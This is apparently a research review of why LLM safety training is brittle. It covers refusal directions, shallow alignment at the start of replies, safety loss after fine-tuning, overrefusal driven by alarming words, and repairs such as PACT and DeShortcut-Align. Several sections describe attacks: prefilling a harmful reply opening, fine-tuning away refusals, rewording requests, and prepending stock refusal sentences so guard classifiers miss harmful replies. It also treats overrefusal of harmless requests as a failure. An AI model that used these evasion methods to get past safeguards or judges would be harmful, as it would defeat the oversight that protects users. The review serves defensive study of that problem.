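Some directions related to harmful behaviour form long before safety training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. They looked for directions for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, they had the model write about a character with the trait and one without it, then took the difference between the average activations for the two.

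Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until a model can write coherent text. Adding a direction from the base model still made the finished chat model express the corresponding trait more strongly. The directions kept changing during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end. Post-training weakened the effect of the directions for evil and sycophancy, mostly during preference training.

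The main results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The exception was the evil direction, which had almost no effect on the chat model when taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Refusal was not among the four traits, and it may well develop differently. Cruel and rude characters are common in stories and online arguments, but text in which an assistant politely declines a request is much more specialised. The refusal direction changed between the base and chat versions, while the truthfulness direction that Du and colleagues studied stayed much the same, as the persona directions did. A classifier trained on the base model's activations recognised true statements in the chat versions about as accurately as one trained on the chat versions themselves, with differences of under 4 points.

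The effects of pretraining on refusal can also persist through safety training, even when they don't show up at first. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six versions of a model that were trained on different data in the last part of pretraining. After the same supervised fine-tuning, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The same preference training then made them differ more. The variation between versions, relative to the variation between repeated runs, became about five times as large.

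### Which claim fits best

I think the evidence favours the claim that safety training ties existing word knowledge to refusal. Base models have directions for harmful behaviour early on, and pushing a base model along a chat model's refusal direction can make it refuse. The largest change is in how strongly harmful requests lead to refusal. The earlier finding that a word's embedding predicts how the word shifts refusal also fits this claim, because embeddings mostly reflect how words are used in text. However, that finding comes from a finished chat model, so safety training could have altered the embeddings.

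The other two claims are each partly right. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused some harmful prompts, so in that model training had a weak tie to build on. But if training had only amplified that tie, the base model's direction should still matter in the Instruct model, and it hardly does. The claim that training creates the direction is more plausible for a refusal direction computed from whole requests, which changes a lot after pretraining, than for one based on what harm words have in common.

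I am moderately confident in this for harmful requests and less confident for single words, because none of these studies measured how much one word affects whether a base model refuses.

### The checkpoint experiment

Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the word table at several checkpoints during safety training, which would show when the sensitivity appears. It would be better to start in pretraining. OLMo-3-7B would be a good choice because its developers have released checkpoints from pretraining and later stages.

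Crossed differencing suits this experiment because researchers could use it to fit a direction even in a base model that answers every request. At each checkpoint, they would measure:

- how much of the difference between harm words and their twins all the words share, and whether that shared part points the same way as in the finished model
- how closely the word ranking matches the finished model's ranking
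- how much a harm word raises the logit gap compared with its twin
- how much adding the direction raises the logit gap.

The logit gap is preferable to counting refusals here, because a base model may almost never refuse.

If safety training creates the direction, the shared part should be small in the base model and grow during training. If safety training links existing knowledge to refusal, the shared part and much of the ranking should already be present in the base model, but harm words should barely affect the logit gap until safety training starts. If safety training only strengthens an existing link, harm words should raise the gap slightly even before it starts, and the effect should then grow with little change in the ranking.

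The researchers would need to use the same prompt format at every checkpoint, and ideally repeat the test in a second format, given how the chat template affected Qwen2.5-7B. They would also need a comparison model that gets the same post-training without the refusal examples. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the sensitivity came from learning to refuse or from learning to act as a chat assistant.

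Even then, the experiment would show only when the sensitivity appears. To test whether the training examples cause it, researchers could randomly split the harm words into two groups and add harmless requests using words from one group, paired with helpful answers, to the safety training data. If training ties words to refusal, those words should then shift refusal less than the others. If they shift it just as much, the sensitivity probably depends on something the examples don't easily change.

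## In what ways does dependence on a few tokens make safety training brittle?

Safety training is brittle if a small change that shouldn't affect a model's safe behaviour greatly affects it. The change can be to the wording of the prompt, the opening of the reply, or the model's weights.

| What changes | Example of a small change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | "Kill" becomes "stop" in the Python question | Whether the model refuses |
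| Opening of the reply | A reply to a harmful request starts with "Sure" instead of "I" | Whether harmful content follows |
| Weights | A developer trains the model on 100 everyday instructions | Refusal of harmful requests |

Safety training is brittle in this sense if a model's refusals change when they shouldn't. A model should respond differently when a new word changes what the user is asking for. It is also hardly surprising that a model trained on a hundred answers to harmful requests starts to answer such requests, although the speed of the change may be. Much of the research on later fine-tuning uses harmful data, so it is weaker evidence of brittleness than it first appears.

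### Two opposite errors from one cause

A model that gives too much weight to wording can refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, and can also answer a harmful request because the wording is plain. Errors that look like too much caution can therefore have the same cause as errors that look like too little.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score $s$ is above some threshold, and computes the score as

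$$s = h + b\,w$$

Here $h$ is the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, $w$ is 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain wording, and $b$ is the weight on wording. In this invented example, $h$ is 3 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one.

| Request and wording | Score if $b$ = 1 | Score if $b$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 4 | 6 |
| Harmful, plain | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless, alarming | 2 | 4 |
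| Harmless, plain | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 1, a threshold of 2.5 gives the right response in all four cases. With a weight of 3, no threshold works for all four, because the harmless request in alarming words scores higher than the harmful request in plain ones. A threshold of 2.5 refuses both of these requests, 4.5 answers both, and 3.5 refuses the harmless one and answers the harmful one. The developer can't avoid both errors by changing the threshold unless the weight $b$ is below 2, the difference between the two values of $h$.

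This may help explain why models that refused more of the harmful prompts in Cui and colleagues' tests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. We would expect this pattern if developers had mostly chosen different thresholds for refusal and had done less to reduce the models' reliance on wording.

The evidence that single words cause overcautious refusals is much stronger than the evidence that they cause harmful replies, since replacing the most influential word in harmful prompts produced few extra harmful replies. Larger changes in wording seem to matter more, as with the indirectly worded requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT. People who want harmful help can exploit this by trying different wordings.

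### Why the opening of the reply matters so much

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities at each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how these models begin a reply.

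A model like this can look safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest once that token is there:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

Suppose the base model starts its reply to a harmful request with a compliant opening with probability 0.7, and then completes the harmful answer with probability 0.9, so that it gives the answer 63% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful answer becomes very rare. But if a reply does start with a compliant opening, the model still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

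The measured effect is smaller than in this example but still large. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies to the 330 requests under normal conditions. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given the first forty, 57.0%.

The opening words of a reply can also make a model with no safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can evidently continue a refusal without safety training, so the training can achieve a good deal just by making them start one.

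Qi and colleagues suggest that training changes so little after the opening because people who write example replies don't start with a harmful answer and then refuse. Another possible explanation is that in reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback only on replies it has generated itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets feedback on what to do after a harmful opening.

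Two more recent papers look at the gradient, which determines how much each training token changes the weights. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they depend on less context and influence everything that follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later in the reply. This agrees with the earlier finding, but comparing two finished models can't show how the difference between them arose.

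Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, base their explanation on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it has begun. When a model trains on an example reply, the push on the logit of the correct next token $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model reads a harmful request and gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of the reply. Training on a refusal then pushes that token up with a strength of 0.98. After "I cannot help with", the model may already give "that" a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. The later tokens of a refusal teach the model little because it already expects them.

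To check this, Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. Their mathematical argument assumes a value close to 1. At an average of 0.5, the average push is still half its maximum, so the argument is better at explaining why the opening changes most than why later tokens would hardly change at all.

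An experiment by Qi and colleagues helps to choose between these explanations. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on everyday instructions and 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training cases with harmful requests, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Afterwards, the model continued a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and a forty-token one 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%.

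So the later part of a reply can change quickly if the training examples contain something unexpected there. This fits the explanations based on training examples and on consistency, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that later tokens always get a weak signal because of their position.

### What happens when someone trains the model further

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own task. Even if all their data is harmless, the model may then refuse fewer harmful requests, but the size of this effect varies greatly.

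*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on just 100 harmless examples raised harmful replies from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions in a comparison model fell by only about 10%. Qi and colleagues found smaller effects. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, but only to 3.3% after training on maths problems. In Gemma-1.1-7B, they rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9% after training on any of three harmless datasets.

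At the low end, Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, 2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, and the share of HarmBench requests it answered harmfully rose from 7% to 8%. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the damage when the dataset was small, so the training method may account for part of the difference.

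#### Finding the output safety tokens

If safety training works mainly by making certain reply tokens more likely, then further training might undo it by making them less likely again. Wang and colleagues looked for these output safety tokens by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model. The instruct model replied to harmful questions, and both models then gave probabilities for every possible next token at each position in those replies. The score of a token $v$ is its average difference in probability:

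$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{instruct}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\big]$$

The researchers kept the 50 tokens with the highest scores. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. The score is an average over all positions, so a common token that becomes slightly more likely in many places can outrank a rare one that becomes much more likely in one place.

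To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers added 5 to their logits, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 148. On a set of harmful prompts, harmful replies fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they boosted random tokens instead, the rate was 35.0%. This is a weak control, because most random tokens are so unlikely in a given reply that even this boost would rarely change the output.

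Blocking the 50 tokens had a much smaller effect, raising harmful replies from 33.5% to 41.5%. The researchers conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens. However, they seem to have tested the base model, since the instruct model's rate of harmful replies on the same benchmark was only 3%. The results show that making these tokens more likely is enough to produce safe replies, but they are poor evidence that a safety-trained model needs them to refuse.

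The researchers also tracked the safety tokens while training the instruct model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. The tokens' average probability and the share of safe replies both fell. Learning from the harmful examples could have caused both declines, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

#### Holding the tokens in place

A stronger test is to prevent the drift and see whether the model stays safe. PACT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty when the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the 50 tokens move away from the original model's. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a simpler method called safety token regularization. They take one or more of the words "I", "cannot" and "can't" from typical refusals, and penalise the squared change in their logits:

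$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{t,k}\big(\ell^{\,\text{original}}_{t,k} - \ell^{\,\text{new}}_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the logit of safety token $k$ at position $t$ (leaving out a factor for length), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Qi and colleagues had earlier limited how far the model's probabilities could move at the first five token positions of each reply, regardless of which tokens appeared there.

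The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. The tests and judges differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Further training | Constraint on | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | First five tokens | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | First five tokens | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
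| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca instructions | "I" | 0.0 | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca instructions | "I" | 1.4 | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | "I" | 0.0 | 62.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, 10% harmful | 50 tokens (PACT) | 7.0 | 94.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News topics, 10% harmful | 50 tokens (PACT) | 7.0 | 95.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths, 10% harmful | 50 tokens (PACT) | 9.5 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
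| Gemma-2-9B | Maths, 10% harmful | 50 tokens (PACT) | 0.0 | 86.0 | 14.5 |

Every constraint prevented most of the damage, usually with little loss of performance on the new task. With PACT, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 80.9% of the maths problems, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint on the first five tokens worked less well when Wang and colleagues tried it on the same model and data. The model still gave harmful replies to 80% of the HarmBench requests and got no better at maths.

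But Bach and Tran found that constraining random tokens also made the model safer, so these results don't show that the chosen tokens are special. Bach and Tran are unsure why this happens. A penalty on almost any logits may keep the model closer to its original state.

Tests of PACT's separate parts support the same conclusion. On the news data, the rate of harmful replies to HarmBench was 73.0% with a penalty on all tokens and still 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the 50 safety tokens. Giving more weight to the highest-scoring tokens lowered the rate to 51.5%.

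The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing what the penalty compares the model with, which helped far more than narrowing the penalty to a few tokens. The original model is less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is also given the start of a harmful answer, so its probabilities in that case are a poor standard of safe behaviour. PACT therefore mixes in the probabilities that the original model gives without the request.

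#### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues found that the tendency to refuse partly survives fine-tuning on harmless data. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into logits for refusing and complying tokens at the start of the reply. After fine-tuning, the refusing tokens' logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the complying tokens' logits rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful replies by 50% without changing the weights. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal.

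One proposed explanation for the fragility is sharpness, which measures the largest effect that a small change in the weights can have on the probability of a refusal. After harmless fine-tuning, the sharpness of refusal in part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before. In the comparison model, sharpness for science questions was only about 1.2 times as high.

The higher sharpness may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. As in the formula from Lyu and colleagues, the slope is small when the model gives the refusal a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. A model that refuses less will therefore tend to have higher sharpness on this measure, whatever made it refuse less.

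In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical theory of why harmless training can make a model less safe. They assume that safe behaviour is sensitive to changes in the weights along only a few directions, and that training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights in other directions. They also assume that the curvature of the task's loss gradually bends the path towards the sensitive directions.

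The movement is then like that of a car accelerating from rest. With constant acceleration $\gamma$, the distance $d$ moved in a sensitive direction grows with the square of the training time $t$. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance:

$$d \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2, \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sharpness of the sensitive direction, and the safety loss is how much the log-probability of safe replies falls. The paper states these relationships as lower bounds for early training, without fixed constants. Doubling the training time would multiply the safety loss by 16, which could explain why a model seems fine for a while and then fails quickly.

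Springer and colleagues call the damage structurally inevitable, but this is true only if their conditions hold. Gemma-1.1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed very little after harmless training, which suggests that the acceleration can be very weak in practice. The theory also concerns a few directions in the weights, not a few tokens in the prompt or reply.

### One weakness or three?

Safety training's weakness at the opening of a reply overlaps with its weakness under later fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six weight updates raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few reply tokens changed most. Limiting the change in those probabilities prevented most of the damage, and Guo and colleagues partly undid similar damage by supplying the opening of the reply.

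Bach and colleagues measured both weaknesses in four chat models, before and after extra training meant to extend safe behaviour to the later parts of a reply. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies when the researchers supplied a harmful opening to the reply, and when they instead fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions.

| Model | Harmful opening, before | Harmful opening, after | Harmless fine-tuning, before | Harmless fine-tuning, after |
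|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

The extra training reduced both weaknesses in every model, which is what we would expect if they had a common cause. But it used harmful requests, so it was also additional safety training and could have reduced each one separately. In the "before" columns, models with more of one weakness don't tend to have more of the other, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable to a harmful opening and the least affected by fine-tuning.

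A defense can also protect a model against ordinary harmful requests but not against harmful openings. Bach and colleagues tested SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, two methods that restrict how fine-tuning changes the weights. After fine-tuning with these methods, the model gave harmful replies to at most 11% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 21% to 26% after plain LoRA. With a harmful opening, the rate was 69% to 73%, not much lower than the 78% for plain LoRA and well above the 47% before fine-tuning.

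Sensitivity to words in the prompt is the hardest to place, because no published study appears to measure it and the loss of safety under fine-tuning in the same models. It could have a different cause and still get worse when fine-tuning weakens refusal. Suppose the probability of refusing depends on a margin $m$, the logarithm of the odds of refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

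If a harmful request has a margin of 6, replacing a word that contributes 2 to the margin lowers refusal from 99.8% to 98.2%. If fine-tuning has already reduced the margin to 2, the same replacement lowers refusal from 88% to 50%. Fine-tuning has made the model far more brittle without increasing the word's effect on the margin.

The evidence therefore suggests that the three weaknesses are only partly related. Dependence on the opening of the reply explains much, but not all, of the damage from fine-tuning. Sensitivity to words in the prompt probably has a separate cause, because it involves how the model assesses the request rather than how it expresses a refusal.

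### What this means for safety scores

If refusal depends on wording, a model's score depends on which words the test contains. In Kwon's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming and 8% of the plainly worded ones. At those rates, it would refuse 54% of harmless requests on a benchmark with nine alarming prompts for every plain one, and 13% on a benchmark with the opposite mix.

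Many standard tests of harmful requests are full of telltale words, so a high refusal rate on them may not carry over to harmful requests in plainer language. Similarly, a low rate of overrefusal on an old test may mean only that the developer has stopped the model from overreacting to the alarming words in that test. Scores are more informative when researchers report them separately for each combination of harmfulness and wording.

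Another error can come from the guard model, a language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless, which researchers often use to judge whether a reply is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) suspected that guard models treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety even when harmful content follows it.

Some guards are trained on data in which almost every refusal is labeled "unharmful". In WildGuardMix, a public training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts have that label. In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner models, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard that learned to call any reply with a refusal phrase harmless would almost never be wrong on this data.

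The researchers then took 282 harmful replies and added a stock refusal sentence at the start, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For WildGuard-7B, this happened with 37.7% of the replies, more than half of those it had originally judged harmful. Three sentences that weren't refusals changed the verdict on only 0.7%.

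The effect was much weaker in two guards whose training data includes a wider range of safe replies, such as explanations of a danger or offers of other help. Refusal sentences changed these guards' verdicts on about 5% of the replies, hardly more than other sentences did.

Two of the guards in this study also serve as judges in other research. One of them, GuardReasoner-8B, changed its verdict on 16.0% of the replies, against 5.7% with the other sentences. Zhang and colleagues used it to count harmful replies after they replaced words in harmful prompts. Replies to the edited prompts contained fewer refusals, so this error would tend to make the rise in harmful replies look too large. However, the guard also missed about a quarter of the harmful replies without an added sentence in the study by Feng and colleagues, so the true rise could be somewhat larger than Zhang and colleagues reported.

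The problem is more serious for PACT, because Wang and colleagues judged its replies with Llama-Guard-3-8B. PACT keeps tokens such as "I" and "cannot" likely, so it could produce replies that open like a refusal and then provide the harmful content. Adding a refusal sentence at the start changed this guard's verdict on 6.4% of harmful replies in one test set and 12.2% in another. The guard also missed 38% and 49% of the unmodified harmful replies. Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 95% to 13.5%, but a reported rate of 0.0% doesn't mean the model never gave a harmful reply.

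Feng and colleagues reduced the error without retraining the guards. They searched for the attention heads and MLP units that respond to refusal phrases in this way, and switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the units in each of seven guards. On average, adding refusal sentences to the start of harmful replies then changed the verdict on 3.4% of them, down from 16.4%. The guards also caught more of the unmodified harmful replies, 76.7%, up from 71.6%.

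## Can the dependence on words be reduced without losing justified refusals?

A developer can stop a model from refusing the Python question by making it refuse less often overall, but the model would then also answer more harmful requests. A remedy for the dependence on words therefore has to reduce refusals of harmless prompts without reducing refusals of harmful ones.

### Why a uniform change fails the test

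Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 80% of harmless ones, and a developer divides the odds of refusal by 10 on every prompt. Refusal falls by 51 percentage points on harmless prompts and by only 8 on harmful ones. But that smaller drop means the model now fails to refuse 9 harmful prompts in 100 instead of 1.

The fall is smaller for harmful prompts only because their refusal rate started so close to 100%. Comparing the odds of refusal for the two kinds of prompt corrects for this:

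$$S = \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}/(1-p_{\text{harmful}})}{p_{\text{harmless}}/(1-p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

Here each $p$ is a refusal rate, and a larger $S$ means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt better.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% | 80% | 25 |
| After a uniform change | 91% | 29% | 25 |
| After a selective change | 98% | 29% | 120 |

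A uniform change leaves $S$ unchanged, and a selective one raises it. $S$ is a rough measure because it averages over very different prompts. When a refusal rate is near 100%, a handful of prompts can also change $S$ a lot.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tested a crude way to increase refusal, which was to make Llama-3.1-8B begin every reply with a fixed refusal phrase. With the phrase, 99.0% of its replies to AdvBench's harmful requests were safe. But its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose, from 11.0% to 23.7% on OR-Bench Hard and from 10% to 29% on another set.

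### Training on contrasts

If a model refuses requests containing "kill" because the word appeared mostly in harmful training requests, an obvious remedy is to train it on harmless requests that contain the word. DeShortcut-Align, a method Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, does this systematically for models that reason step by step before answering.

The researchers first look for the words in each harmful request that most affect the refusal. They mask one token at a time and measure how much the log-probability of a known refusal changes:

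$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \Big|\,\overline{\log p}\,(\text{refusal} \mid x_i \text{ masked}) - \overline{\log p}\,(\text{refusal} \mid \text{full request})\Big|$$

The bar stands for an average over the tokens of the refusal. Because the score is an absolute value, a token that makes refusal less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely.

GPT-4o then writes a new request that keeps the highest-scoring tokens (at most 15) but reverses the intent, for example by turning a request to attack a computer system into a question about defending one. Another model writes a helpful answer to the new request. These pairs go into the training data alongside the harmful requests. A separate part of the method reduces the model's dependence on the chat template.

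The harmless requests matter particularly in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Reply $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model refuses a harmful request four times out of four, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. It has no reason to stop relying on alarming words, because they already earn full reward. On a harmless request with the same words, three refusals and one helpful answer might earn 0, 0, 0 and 1. The answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each refusal about −0.6, so the model learns to answer.

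#### The paired test

To test this, the researchers took 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and used the same procedure to write a harmless partner for each. They compared two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one trained with ordinary GRPO and one with DeShortcut-Align.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless partners refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 98.67% (148 of 150) | 94.67% (142 of 150) |
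| DeShortcut-Align | 98.00% (147 of 150) | 32.67% (49 of 150) |

After ordinary training, the model hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless requests. DeShortcut-Align stopped about two thirds of the false refusals but led to one more failure on a harmful prompt. It raised $S$ from about 4 to about 100. A uniform change that cut false refusals this much would have lowered refusal of the harmful prompts to roughly 67%.

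This result is less impressive than it looks because the test partners came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the model had already been trained on requests of this type. The two columns also use different standards. A reply to a harmful prompt counts as a success if it avoids complying, while a reply to a harmless prompt counts as refused unless it answers fully and without needless warnings.

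The third is that ordinary GRPO is a very weak starting point. Before any of this training, the model falsely refused under 2% of the prompts in three other benchmarks of harmless requests, XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 74.3%, and DeShortcut-Align left it at 31.0%. So the method removed much of a problem that the training itself had created. (The original model was also unsafe, resisting only 46% of harmful requests on average.)

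These three benchmarks are independent of the procedure, so the improvement extends beyond its own type of prompt. But on wider tests, average resistance to three sets of harmful requests fell from 99.9% to 97.1%. About 1 request in 34 got through, up from about 1 in 1,000, whereas a uniform fall in refusal would predict about 1 in 170. Resistance to three automated attacks that search for ways around refusal rose from 92.7% to 97.7%, which a uniform fall couldn't have produced.

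When supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, the tradeoff was only slightly better than a uniform change would have produced. False refusals fell from 48.7% to 33.7%, and resistance to harmful requests fell from 90.2% to 86.1%. A uniform change would have lowered that resistance to about 83%.

#### Does it matter which words the examples contain?

The contrasting examples account for nearly all of the fall in false refusals. In the GRPO version, they lowered the rate from 74.3% to 28.7% without the template part of the method, which alone lowered it only to 70.0%.

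Finding the right words seems to matter less than adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the supervised version, Liu and colleagues also built contrasting examples around randomly chosen tokens from the harmful requests. These lowered false refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, while examples built around the highest-scoring tokens lowered them to 28.0%. About two thirds of the benefit therefore came from the resemblance alone. The random version also resisted fewer harmful requests (80.2%, against 85.9%), so the scores did help. The trigger examples from Xue and colleagues relied on the same kind of resemblance.

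### A repair without contrasts

Li and colleagues tried to fix a different weakness, in which unusual spellings can stop a model from refusing a harmful request. Public safety datasets seem to lack such spellings, so the researchers altered half of the harmful training prompts and paired them with refusals. They trained 55 checkpoints, varying the model, training method, amount of data and random seed.

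None of the preference-trained versions improved consistently across random seeds and sets of training prompts. Supervised fine-tuning largely removed the weakness in three of five model families, but only by raising refusal everywhere. In those three families, refusal of the safe XSTest prompts rose by 19 to 61 points.

This fails the test for a remedy, possibly because of the training data. If odd spellings appear only in requests that the model should refuse, it can do well in training by treating the spelling itself as a sign of harm, which would replace one shortcut with another. Adding harmless requests in the same spellings, with helpful answers, might have prevented this. Li and colleagues conclude more cautiously that such examples are necessary but not sufficient, at least with the small-scale fine-tuning they used.

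### Changing how refusals are written

The replies in training examples can also encourage shortcuts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the refusals in a safety dataset into a refusal statement (a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 everyday instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the replies to the harmful requests were written. A model trained on rationales alone explains why a harmful request is illegal or dangerous, without announcing a refusal. The table shows the percentage of prompts that two of the models answered. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and OKTest, and the harmful ones come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

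| Replies in the safety data | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 40 | 2, 2 | 52 | 1, 0 |
| Statement only | 46 | 3, 2 | 55 | 5, 1 |
| Rationale only | 65 | 2, 6 | 76 | 4, 6 |
| Rationale that names the request | 75 | 4, 5 | 84 | 6, 8 |

Removing the statement made both models answer about 25 more of every 100 harmless prompts, and rationales that name the specific request (such as counterfeiting money) helped further. They also answered slightly more of the harmful prompts. In Mistral-7B, this rise was about as large as a uniform change would produce.

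Harder tests give better evidence that the change is selective. On four benchmarks that include disguised harmful requests, the models trained on statements and rationales complied with 21% of requests (Llama) and 16% (Mistral). The models trained on rationales alone complied with 20% and 15%, whereas a uniform change would have roughly doubled the original rates. The tests did not include models trained on rationales that name the request, so the safety of those models is less certain.

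#### Why would a stock sentence cause overrefusal?

A stock refusal is the same for every request, so a model can learn when to produce it from any cue that marks harmful requests, including a single word. To predict a rationale about counterfeiting, the model has to use more of the request's content.

Kim and Kim tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. The phrase contains no refusal, but the Llama model then answered only 45% of the harmless prompts, close to the 40% it answered with the refusal statement. Replacing the single refusal statement with 15 differently worded ones raised that 40% to 55%. Repeating a fixed opening therefore seems to reduce answers to harmless prompts more than the refusing words in it do.

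They also removed tokens from safe XSTest prompts to see which ones affected the Llama model's uncertainty about its first reply token, then sorted the influential tokens by hand. In the model trained with refusal statements, the influential tokens were risky words in 48 of 79 prompts and uninformative words in another 24. In the model trained on rationales alone, they were meaningful parts of the request in 78 of the 79. The sorting involves judgement, and uncertainty about the first token is not the same as refusal, but the difference between the two models is very large.

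A further experiment linked the effect to particular words. The researchers chose five keywords and trained five versions of the Llama model, one for each keyword, on the same harmful requests. In each version's training data, only the replies to requests containing its keyword (about 51 of the 256) began with a refusal statement. They tested each version on 50 harmless requests per keyword.

| Keyword in the harmless request | Answered, no statements in training | Answered, statements tied to this keyword | Answered, statements tied to another keyword (average) |
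|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 89% |

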